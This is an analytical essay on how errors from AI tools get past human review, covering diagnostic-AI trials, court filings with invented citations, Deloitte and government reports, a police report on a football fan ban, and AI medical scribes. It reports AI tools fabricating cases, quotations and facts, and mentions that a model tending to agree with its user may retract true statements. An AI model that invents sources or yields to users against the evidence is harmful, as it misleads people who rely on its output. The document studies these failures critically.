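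In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologist using AMIE reported a hallucination that was likely to matter clinically. Yet the specialists found significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments, compared with 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The specialists preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties.

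The cardiologists had the original scans and test results, so they could compare AMIE's claims with the evidence. In one case, AMIE described abnormal muscle tissue in the heart's left ventricle that the imaging report didn't mention, and it withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, AMIE didn't have the dates of two tests, and it concluded that their measurements of the heart's pumping conflicted and that one must be wrong. The cardiologist found from the patient's chart that both were correct, because the patient had been treated between the tests.

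The 6.5% figure includes only hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed. It leaves out any invented finding that fooled one of them, although the specialists might still have marked it as an error. AMIE's readiness to correct itself is only partly reassuring, because a model that tends to agree with its user might withdraw a true statement just as easily. The trial used past records, so it measured the quality of written assessments, not patient outcomes.

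The largest trials that Sánchez reviews, which tested tools that look for one kind of abnormality, also show a benefit. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients with AI support, compared with 40.4% without it.

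The Swedish result is consistent with the mammogram experiment with planted errors. The experiment measured what happens when the advice is wrong, while the trial measured the combined effect of right and wrong advice from a real tool. Checking a spot that such a tool marks also takes a doctor much less work than checking a diagnosis based on a patient's whole history.

In open-ended diagnosis, doctors have sometimes relied too little on AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4. Those doctors scored 76% and the others 74%, which wasn't a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work suggesting that doctors may benefit more if they are trained in AI or work through cases with the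 model.

Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports research in which adding a human checker to an AI that outperformed people made the results significantly worse. The skin specialists likewise rejected correct advice 61 times. Telling staff to distrust the tool after a few bad cases may therefore cause more errors than it prevents.

Whether a tool does more good than harm depends on the user as well as the tool. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the doctor's. Suppose also that, as in the dermatology study, a doctor who is wrong adopts the tool's right answer 64% of the time, and a doctor who is right resists its wrong answer 64% of the time. In 1,000 decisions, a doctor who is right 70% of the time alone would correct about 173 errors and lose about 25 right answers. A specialist who is right 97% of the time would correct about 17 errors and lose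 about 35 right answers, so the tool would make her slightly less accurate. To benefit from it, she would have to resist its wrong answers more than about 82% of the time when she is right.

The calculation treats every error as equally serious, which is rarely true. In the dermatology study, nearly five wrong answers were corrected for every correct answer abandoned. The tool would still have done more harm than good if each abandoned answer had harmed patients more than five times as much as each correction had helped them. For example, one switch to a wrong answer that delays cancer treatment could easily outweigh several corrected diagnoses of a mild rash.

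The balance can also shift as people get used to a tool. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. Something else may have caused the decline. But if doctors do lose skill this way, comparing their work with and without the tool will make the tool look more helpful, because they will make more mistakes without it.

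## How false citations pass through the courts

The experiments with doctors end when the participant settles on an answer. Court cases show what can happen after that, because lawyers put their arguments in writing and judges often publish the errors they find. Legal citations are also easy to check. Each gives the volume and page where a decision should appear, or its number in a legal database, so anyone with access can look it up. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check, since a false citation weakens their opponent's case, and so do judges, who have to get the law right.

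### Mata v. Avianca, step by step

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. To support a longer deadline, Mata's lawyers cited several court decisions that did not exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel traced how this happened in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

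Steven Schwartz, who had always practised in state courts, did the research and wrote the document. ChatGPT gave him a decision called "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", which discussed the treaty's deadline and whether a bankruptcy could pause it. Schwartz testified that he looked for the full decision and couldn't find it. It is unclear from his testimony whether he looked before the first filing or only before a later one. He assumed that the case was unpublished or hard to get, and said, "I just never thought it could be made up."

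Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, reviewed and signed the document. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. He then declared under penalty of perjury that the contents were true, and filed the document on 1 March 2023.

Avianca's lawyers found the problem within two weeks. They told the court that they couldn't locate most of the cases and that the few they had found didn't support Mata's argument. They named seven of the missing decisions. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the filing. Castel searched for the cases himself, couldn't find several of them and ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.

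The lawyers sent excerpts of all but one of the decisions. The "Varghese" text looked like a real decision, with three real judges and a docket number, but the number belonged to another case. The text first described a claim over the death of George Varghese, then one by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to let board. It also cited other nonexistent decisions. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that it was not authentic. Schwartz had treated text from ChatGPT as evidence that ChatGPT's citation was real. Checking whether a cited case exists requires a source other than the tool that produced the citation.

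The lawyers began to admit what had happened only on 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's reply. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had told the truth when Avianca or the court first questioned the cases. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

When Schwartz and his firm hired a lawyer to defend them, that lawyer's first brief accidentally listed three of the fake cases in its table of legal authorities. The lawyer caught and corrected the mistake, which Castel cited as an example of the harm that fake decisions can do.

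### What Charlotin's database counts

Since the spring of 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept a public database of court decisions about material that AI tools have made up. It had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 by 23 November.

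Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out cases where one side merely accuses the other, but he makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was used. Most entries concern invented cases, but he also records false quotations, misstated rulings and citations to decisions that a higher court has overturned.

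The total is therefore a count of decisions, not of false citations or punished lawyers. An entry may concern a single false quotation or nine invented cases, and many entries record only a warning. Vaquill found that Charlotin had marked 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers as leading to a professional sanction.

An error appears in the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there. The large share of American cases is therefore weak evidence that American lawyers are more careless than others. If an opponent points out a false citation and the lawyer quietly corrects it, the database probably won't include it.

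Even judges who suspect a false citation don't always look it up. In a January 2026 case from Topeka, Kansas, the court warned a man representing himself about AI use but did not establish whether his brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through a citation checker he had built and found at least two.

We also can't calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Suppose they submit 100,000 such filings in one year, 1% contain a false citation, and judges mention a tenth of those in their decisions. The database gains 100 entries. If they submit 400,000 the next year, only 0.5% contain a false citation, and judges mention the same share, the database gains 200 entries, twice as many, even though the error rate has halved.

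The same uncertainty affects the recent decline. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, which is plausible, but some of it may be due to decisions that have not been added yet. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, about 940 entries must date from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older decisions since then. The figure for the third quarter may therefore still rise considerably.

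Errors may also be getting harder to spot. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the same court as saying that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. A reader can discover an invented case with one search, but has to read a real one to find that a lawyer has misquoted it. If AI tools invent fewer cases and misstate more real ones, the number of entries could fall faster than the number of errors.

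Charlotin considers the problem fairly small. "I don't think there are that many cases," he told Robert. Courts handle millions of cases a year, so he is right that those with known false citations are a tiny fraction. But his database can't show how many others went unnoticed.

### Who files false citations

Most people caught submitting false citations don't have a lawyer. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, an analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, used an October 2025 copy of Charlotin's database. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, made a separate count by searching published Canadian decisions for phrases judges use when they can't find a cited case.

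| Count | Decisions | Filings by people without a lawyer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to October 2025 (Pfefferkorn) | 274 | 160 | 58% |
| United States, to October 2026 (Vaquill) | 1,492 | 885 | 59% |
| Canada, January 2024 to March 2026 (Macintosh Zheng) | 111 | 87 | 78% |

(Pfefferkorn's total covers only lawyers, paralegals and people without a lawyer.)

The American share hardly changed in a year, although the number of decisions grew more than fivefold. So lawyers were still filing false citations long after Mata had made the risk well known. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

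Many people without a lawyer turn to AI because they can't afford one. They have no colleague to review the draft and often no access to a professional database. Macintosh Zheng points out that they also have no reason to suspect a confidently worded, well-formatted list of cases. Their false citations go straight from the tool to the opponent and the judge.

The 111 Canadian decisions, from 42 courts and tribunals, identified at least 211 non-existent cases. The real number of false citations is probably higher, because in 54 decisions the judge mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them. Seven of the decisions date from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. Judges found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 of the decisions. Macintosh Zheng calls the problem systemic, but he is building a tool that verifies citations and so, like Charlotin, has a commercial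 interest in it. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a British tracker of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October 2026.

In Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, 56% of the filings came from lawyers on the plaintiff's side and 31% from defence lawyers, and the rest fit neither category. She identified 129 firms and government offices. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

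These figures don't show that lawyers in small firms make more mistakes. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so one would need to compare the 90% with their share of all court filings. Her explanation is still reasonable. A lawyer who works alone has the least time and the fewest colleagues to check a draft, and the most to gain from a tool meant to save work.

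The AI tool behind a false citation is usually unknown. Pfefferkorn could identify it in only 34 cases, of which 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved products from Westlaw, a legal publisher. Vaquill's later count is similar. ChatGPT appears in about half of the 117 entries that name a tool, and products made for lawyers appear in roughly 30 to 40. ChatGPT may lead simply because more people use it.

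### Real cases with false quotations

The brief in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) would have passed a check that its cited cases existed. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug offences and appealed against the longer sentence he received for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload case documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI system, which produced a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours.

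All the authorities that the judges questioned were real, but three quotations attributed to them were made up. One was supposedly from the official commentary on sentencing, and the other two from earlier decisions of the same court. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so Howe hadn't simply attached genuine quotations to the wrong sources.

The brief also misstated both decisions. It claimed that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a sentence increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did remove the increase, but because of a dispute over how to count participants. The brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that Anthony had directed or supervised anyone, though Anthony had admitted doing so.

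Anyone who looked up the volume and page numbers would have found two real decisions on the right subject. The specialists in the dermatology experiment had a similar problem when a passage from a real guideline seemed to support a wrong answer. Howe worked for six hours but didn't do the support check, which here meant opening two decisions and looking for two sentences.

The judges became suspicious partly by luck, because Howe had filed the brief as "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found the false quotations during their own review, and in their written opinion they didn't credit the prosecution with noticing anything. Howe admitted the errors when the judges asked him to explain. They removed him from the case and ordered new briefs, which delayed the decision on Farris's sentence.

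Howe had practised for 40 years and used a product from an established legal publisher. The judges wrote that neither the source of the tool nor the fact that the cases were real excused him. They cited a study by Magesh and colleagues, which had already shown that research tools made for lawyers can hallucinate.

### False citations on both sides

Neither side caught the other's false citations in a dispute over legal fees between Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, and the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi. In an *Order to Show Cause* (2025), Judge Sharion Aycock of the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi told the lawyers for both sides to bring her copies of six cases that she couldn't find. None of the six existed, and the city's lawyers had cited four of them and Withers's lawyers the other two.

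A judge can't assume that a citation is sound just because the other side hasn't objected. Withers's lawyers answered a brief that relied on an invented case, apparently without looking up the case, and Aycock raised the matter on her own initiative. In Mata, by contrast, Avianca's lawyers caught the same kind of error in two weeks.

The US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026) describes how the four lawyers divided the work. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer wrote the filings without verifying the results from the tool she used, and a local lawyer also signed them. Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, drafted hers with an AI program called First Drafts. Kathryn Williams, for the city, used a research tool built for the places where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi.

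The local lawyers' signatures added no protection. Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway discussed the substance of Withers's filings with Wilson but didn't check the citations. Mark McClinton had let Williams put his signature on earlier filings that he hadn't read, and she put it on these too. He didn't know she was filing them and didn't read them when the court's automatic notice arrived. Both local lawyers said they hadn't known their colleagues were using AI.

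Williams's firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify the tool's output, and she had attended training on AI. She stressed to the judge that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this and quoted another court, which had called such an outcome "a stroke of pure luck". An invented citation attached to a correct statement is especially hard to notice, because a reader who knows the law will agree with the statement and see little reason to look up the case.

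The judge's own search had missed some errors. After her order, Ridgeway checked every citation in Withers's filings and found a false quotation and other misstatements of law in several other documents, along with a second appearance of one of the invented cases. Ridgeway found these errors only because the first ones had prompted a full audit.

Wilson, too, filed false citations again after being caught. She apologised at a hearing in January 2026, but in March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited non-existent cases and statutes. She again admitted that she hadn't verified them.

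Aycock cancelled the trial and removed all four lawyers, so Withers and the city had to find new ones. She fined Williams $3,500, Wilson $2,500 and each local lawyer $1,000.

### When a false citation reaches the ruling

In these three disputes, someone found the false material before a judge relied on it. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, however, the trial judge signed an order based on false material.

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in Georgia in April 2022. He notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publishing a notice instead of having the papers delivered to her, and the court granted the divorce that July. Shahid, who had moved to Texas after the couple separated, asked the court in October 2023 to reopen the case, arguing that her husband hadn't tried hard enough to find her (Akron Legal News, 2025). The trial court refused in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist.

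The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had apparently written the order. Judges in many state courts commonly ask lawyers to prepare orders for them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. This practice weakens the judge's check, because a judge reads a brief as one side's argument but may read a proposed order mainly to see whether it reaches the intended result. If the judge signs the order without checking the lawyer's citations, they become part of the court's reasoning.

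Shahid pointed out the two fictitious cases when she appealed. Her husband's side didn't respond, and its own brief contained more fake citations. Mealey's *Georgia Court Imposes $2,500 Sanction After Fake Cites In Briefing* (2025) reports that one of them misstated the law on claiming legal fees for an appeal. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025), writing for the Georgia Court of Appeals, cancelled the trial court's order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalised Lynch. If Shahid had accepted the refusal or lacked the money to appeal, the order would probably have stood.

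The same thing happened at least twice more in Georgia within a year. In *Payne v. State*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in May 2026, a prosecutor had supplied the false material. Charlotin lists two invented and two misrepresented cases. The Supreme Court cancelled the trial judge's order. In June, the Court of Appeals criticised an order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. The order misquoted real cases, ignored binding precedent and relied on at least one hallucinated case. EDRM's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026) quotes the appeal judges as finding it "regrettable" that the trial court had noticed none of these errors.

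Judges' offices also produce such errors. In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings after the parties' lawyers pointed out mistakes in them. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued a decision in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix that contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in schools. The order named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, both judges attributed the errors to AI use by their staff. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search service. Both drafts had gone out before the offices' usual review.

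False citations have also been found or alleged in decisions elsewhere. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four invented cases and an invented scholarly work, according to Charlotin's database. The next month, India's Supreme Court asked for a list of disputed citations after a company director's lawyer alleged that a tribunal had cited several non-existent Supreme Court judgments.

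Parties to a case have a strong reason to check a ruling that goes against them, but later readers have less. A lawyer who finds a false citation in a genuine court order can confirm that the order exists and may trust the citation for that reason. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that legal databases have had to choose how to display such citations. Castel also worried about the opposite problem, that someone might defy a real ruling by claiming to doubt its authenticity.

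## How errors enter reports, public decisions and medical records

A lawyer who cites a false case usually has an opponent with a reason to look it up, but consultants, police officers and doctors mostly write for readers who have no such reason. A government department pays for a report to get recommendations, and a doctor opens a patient's record to treat the patient. In four recent cases, the people who approved a document missed false statements that journalists or academics later exposed.

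| Document | Who produced or approved it | Who exposed the errors | How long afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Australia's system of welfare penalties, July 2025 | Deloitte, for a federal department | A welfare academic and the *Australian Financial Review* | 7 weeks |
| Health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, May 2025 | Deloitte, for the province's health department | The Independent, a local news outlet | 6 months |
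| Police report on a football match in Birmingham, October 2025 | West Midlands Police, at its most senior level | *The Sunday Times* | 1 month |
| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | The communications department and the Cabinet | News24, a news outlet | About 2 weeks |

The table includes only cases that became public. It can't show how often internal checks succeed, because newspapers don't report it when a department's own staff find an invented reference in a draft and remove it.

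### Deloitte's review of welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. This IT system automates penalties for jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and the department's policy. It delivered a short Statement of Assurance dated 18 June 2025 and a final report dated 4 July.

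On 22 August, a journalist asked the department about false references that a welfare academic had noticed in the report. The enquiry is among the emails that DEWR (2025) released under freedom of information law. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford on six pages, with a publisher, a year and page numbers for each. Crawford confirmed that neither book exists. A law journal article that the report attributed to Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist either.

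A fourth reference gave the correct author, journal, volume and year for an article by Terry Carney, but the wrong title. According to the enquiry, Deloitte had used the article to justify design principles for the IT system, whereas Carney was arguing against placing excessive conditions on welfare. Checking that the reference existed might have led a reader to the real article, but only checking whether the article supported Deloitte's claim would have shown that it was about something else.

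Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. Its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool built on older OpenAI models, for two "publishing related tasks" at the end of the project. In one, they gave the tool a list of sources and draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations and format them to a style guide. In the other, they asked it to shorten a summary of Deanna Amato's court case against the Australian government.

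Formatting citations with an AI tool can introduce errors, because the tool has to supply whatever is missing to complete a citation. Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the false books, so the tool may have turned a blog post into a book by adding a publisher and page numbers. That would fit Deloitte's account that its authors had started with real sources, although it doesn't obviously explain the article by Adams. Shortening a legal summary can also change what it says, and Deloitte later found errors in the Amato summary.

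Staff had some reason to expect mistakes. Deloitte wrote that everyone on the team had received training in using AI responsibly, including the importance of comparing all output with source materials. It said staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, its Australian chief executive accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

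As in the Mississippi court case, finding the first errors prompted a review that found others. Deloitte's staff first told the department that the problem was limited to badly transcribed citations and references. By 2 September, a further review had found more inaccurate output, and the corrected report of 26 September contained a revised Amato summary as well as new footnotes. The department replaced that version on 3 February 2026 to correct more errors, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

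The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte hadn't followed its own policy on telling the client about its other uses of AI. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11 after the department demanded it. This was less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract, as the Australian Greens complained in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

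Deloitte said that correcting the review, which contained false references, didn't change any finding or recommendation, and the department said it had begun work on the urgent recommendations. Deloitte's claim is plausible for the technical findings, because an invented book doesn't affect whether a piece of code applies a rule correctly. Christopher Rudge, an academic critic of the review, hesitated to call all of it illegitimate because other evidence agreed with its conclusions, according to *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*.

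But the references did mislead readers about how much research supported the conclusions. The original Statement of Assurance, DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, listed a review of academic literature among Deloitte's methods, with a footnote citing one of the books falsely attributed to Crawford.

### Invented evidence in a hiring plan

Another Deloitte report used invented research that related more directly to its subject. The report, the Health Human Resources Plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, was 526 pages long and cost 1.6 million Canadian dollars. It covered virtual care, payments to retain staff and the effects of the pandemic on health workers, at a time when the province was short of nurses and doctors. According to CTV News, it was meant to guide the next ten years of hiring.

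The province published the plan in May 2025. In November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that did not exist or appeared not to. Fortune (2025), summarising that investigation, reports that Deloitte based conclusions in cost-effectiveness analyses on made-up papers and credited real researchers with papers they hadn't worked on.

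One invented article supposedly examined the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers within the province instead of from overseas. If a government planning ten years of hiring spends money on local recruitment because of a study that nobody carried out, it may have too little left for a method that works better.

Deloitte Canada said that it "firmly stands behind the recommendations", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The firm had taken the same position in Australia. Without the false sources, the Australian report still has its analysis of the code to support its recommendations, but the Canadian plan loses some of the stated evidence for its comparison of local and overseas recruitment. Correcting a footnote isn't enough to fix this. Deloitte would need real studies that support the same conclusion, or enough other evidence to support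 it without them.

The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations* reports that the province asked Deloitte to check the whole plan. Deloitte had also conducted the Australian review of errors internally, under its chief risk officer. A consulting firm knows its own working papers better than an outsider, but it has an interest in concluding that its recommendations are still sound.

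The province had a warning in September 2025, when Radio-Canada reported false citations in another major government document, the Education Accord. The Independent found the ones in the health plan two months later. It first called those errors "likely" the product of AI, then dropped "likely" when it reported Deloitte's response. An invented paper attributed to a real researcher suggests AI use but doesn't prove it, since people can also fabricate or garble references. In the Australian case, the firm's own letters confirmed that it had used AI.

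### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's communications department published a draft national policy on AI on 10 April 2026, after the Cabinet had approved it for public comment. The public had until 10 June to respond. News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals cited in the draft were fictitious, according to ITWeb (2026). The department confirmed the problem, and on 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing the entire draft because of it.

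DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that at least 10% of the references to academic sources were fictitious. If the share was 10%, a person who looked up 20 of the academic references at random would have had about an 88% chance of finding at least one that didn't exist. This check wouldn't have required any understanding of AI policy. Malatsi later said that his department hadn't interrogated the bibliography, and Whitehead (2026) took the title of *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* from that remark.

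The document passed through two levels of approval, including the Cabinet's, without an effective check of its references. Ministers can't be expected to look up journal articles, and they may reasonably assume that the department has done so. But members of the public may assume that somebody has checked a document with particular care if the Cabinet has approved it.

In April, Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had gone into the draft without proper verification, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). Malatsi inferred this from the kind of error, whereas Deloitte said which tools its staff had used and for what.

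The draft had no legal force, so no company or citizen had to obey a rule based on an invented source. The main effect was delay. By September, the new draft had been delayed until March 2027, eleven months after the first one appeared. Malatsi could have corrected the reference list, as Deloitte's clients did with their reports, and continued the consultation. Instead, he withdrew the draft, saying in a statement reproduced in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) that the failure wasn't just technical and had damaged the draft's integrity and credibility.

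I think withdrawal was the better choice for a consultation. People commenting on a draft policy need to know which evidence the government relied on, and a department that can't explain how its references got into the draft may not know which passages depend on them. The case for withdrawal is weaker for a finished technical review, where the client can examine the remaining evidence directly.

### A football match that never took place

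Public bodies also make decisions long before anyone publishes the evidence. On 16 October 2025, a Safety Advisory Group run by Birmingham City Council decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, mainly because of disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played Ajax there a year earlier.

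The decision drew heavy criticism, and the group met again on 24 October to reconsider it. In a written report, the police told its members that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, investigated for the home secretary. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) reports that one interviewee from the force told his inspectors the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

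The false match attracted the most attention, but it was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed. Most of the others concerned Amsterdam.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw "innocent members of the public into the river" | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group |
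| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official Dutch document mentions one reported assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

People seem to have made at least some of these errors without AI. The force's records of its meeting with the Dutch police gave a figure of about 2,000 officers. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when describing a different match, in Paris. The chief constable at the time, Craig Guildford, later called the figure a "professional assumption". Members of the advisory group could not have distinguished this human error from Copilot's invented match, because both appeared as plain statements in the same police report.

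The group can't have relied on the false match when it first decided on the ban, because the police had not yet mentioned it. Cooke notes that the commanders who recommended the ban would already have had the report's inaccuracies in mind. Even so, an earlier match against West Ham would be little evidence of the risk in Birmingham unless there had been trouble at it.

AI-generated claims about Amsterdam may have mattered more. On 9 October, the group's chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale" for keeping the fans away. A senior commander replied by letter the next day, six days before the ban. The letter described people being thrown into the river and disorder aimed at Muslim communities. According to the Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), some of the questionable information in the letter came from an AI search. The committee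 identifies the force's assessment of events in Amsterdam as the "tipping point" in the decision.

But the chair's question shows that the force preferred a ban before it sent the letter. It also had sound reasons to worry. In September, it had received high-confidence intelligence about local tension, including calls for people to "arm themselves", and there had been real disorder in Amsterdam, some caused by Maccabi fans. The oral briefing at the meeting on 16 October didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies.

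Cooke and the committee both concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, giving too much weight to information that fits an existing belief. On this evidence, the AI search probably strengthened a case that officers had already decided to make, and the ban could well have happened without it. This judgment would change if officers had run the search before they came to prefer a ban.

In an update of August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates complaints against the police in England and Wales, says that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". The original decision came eight days before the briefing, so the briefing can't have underpinned it, though it may have helped to keep the ban in place.

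The force had the means to correct the claims. Its officers had assessed official Dutch documents recording that the person thrown into the canal was a Maccabi fan. It also had a dedicated structure for validating intelligence, but some of the material in the report hadn't gone through it. The commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The advisory group had asked for "robust" information but did not test what it received. The committee considered this a failure because the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record.

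The source of the false match took longer to find than the error itself. On 1 December, Guildford told the committee the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026, he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The committee found that when he gave evidence in January, nobody had told him about Copilot, although others in the force knew. It also received evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, which would have given staff a reason to keep quiet about it.

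The IOPC is now investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The force has since banned AI in similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). A ban would have prevented the false match only if staff had obeyed it, and it would not have corrected the figure of 5,000 officers.

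### From one clinical note to the next

Journalists are less likely to learn of errors in medical records, because the records are confidential. An error may also influence many decisions, each made by someone who has no reason to review the previous one.

A doctor may use an AI scribe, a program that records a consultation, converts the speech to text and drafts a clinical note. The doctor then reads, corrects and signs the draft. Mistakes can arise when the program transcribes a word incorrectly or attributes a statement to the wrong person, or when the language model condenses the conversation. After the doctor signs the note, it looks like any other part of the record.

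Suppose a patient says that her sister is allergic to penicillin, and an AI-drafted note records the allergy as the patient's own. The doctor is running late and signs it. A month later, a second doctor reads the note, chooses a less suitable antibiotic and copies the allergy into a new note. When the patient goes into hospital, an AI tool summarises her record, lists the allergy and cites both notes.

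The summary in this invented case would pass a check that its sources exist, because both notes are real, and a check that they support it, because both say the patient is allergic. The second note depends entirely on the first, although the two look like independent confirmation. A reader could discover the mistake only by going back to the recording or asking the patient.

If an AI scribe records a penicillin allergy that a patient doesn't have, nobody is likely to notice the error from its effects. Her doctors avoid penicillin, she has no reaction, and her treatment appears to have gone smoothly. If the scribe had instead left out a real allergy, the next prescription might make her ill and expose the mistake. Less dramatic omissions can be as hard to find as the false allergy. If a patient mentions chest pain at the end of an appointment about her knee, and the note covers only the knee,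 the next doctor can't tell from the note that she mentioned it.

The doctor who saw the patient is the best person to check the note, ideally before the next patient arrives, because she knows what the patient said and which parts of the body she examined. A week later, she may remember little more than what is in the note. If the hospital has deleted the recording by then, the note may be the only evidence left.

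The West Midlands case shows how a record of a meeting can be unreliable even without AI. A police officer took handwritten notes of the force's video meeting with Dutch commanders, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. Nobody had recorded the meeting and the participants' accounts differed, so Cooke's inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

Suppose each clinician who reads a false statement in a medical record has a 10% chance of noticing and correcting it. If these chances are independent, the statement has a 59% chance of remaining uncorrected after five readers. The true figure is probably higher, because each clinician who copies the statement makes it look better established to the next.

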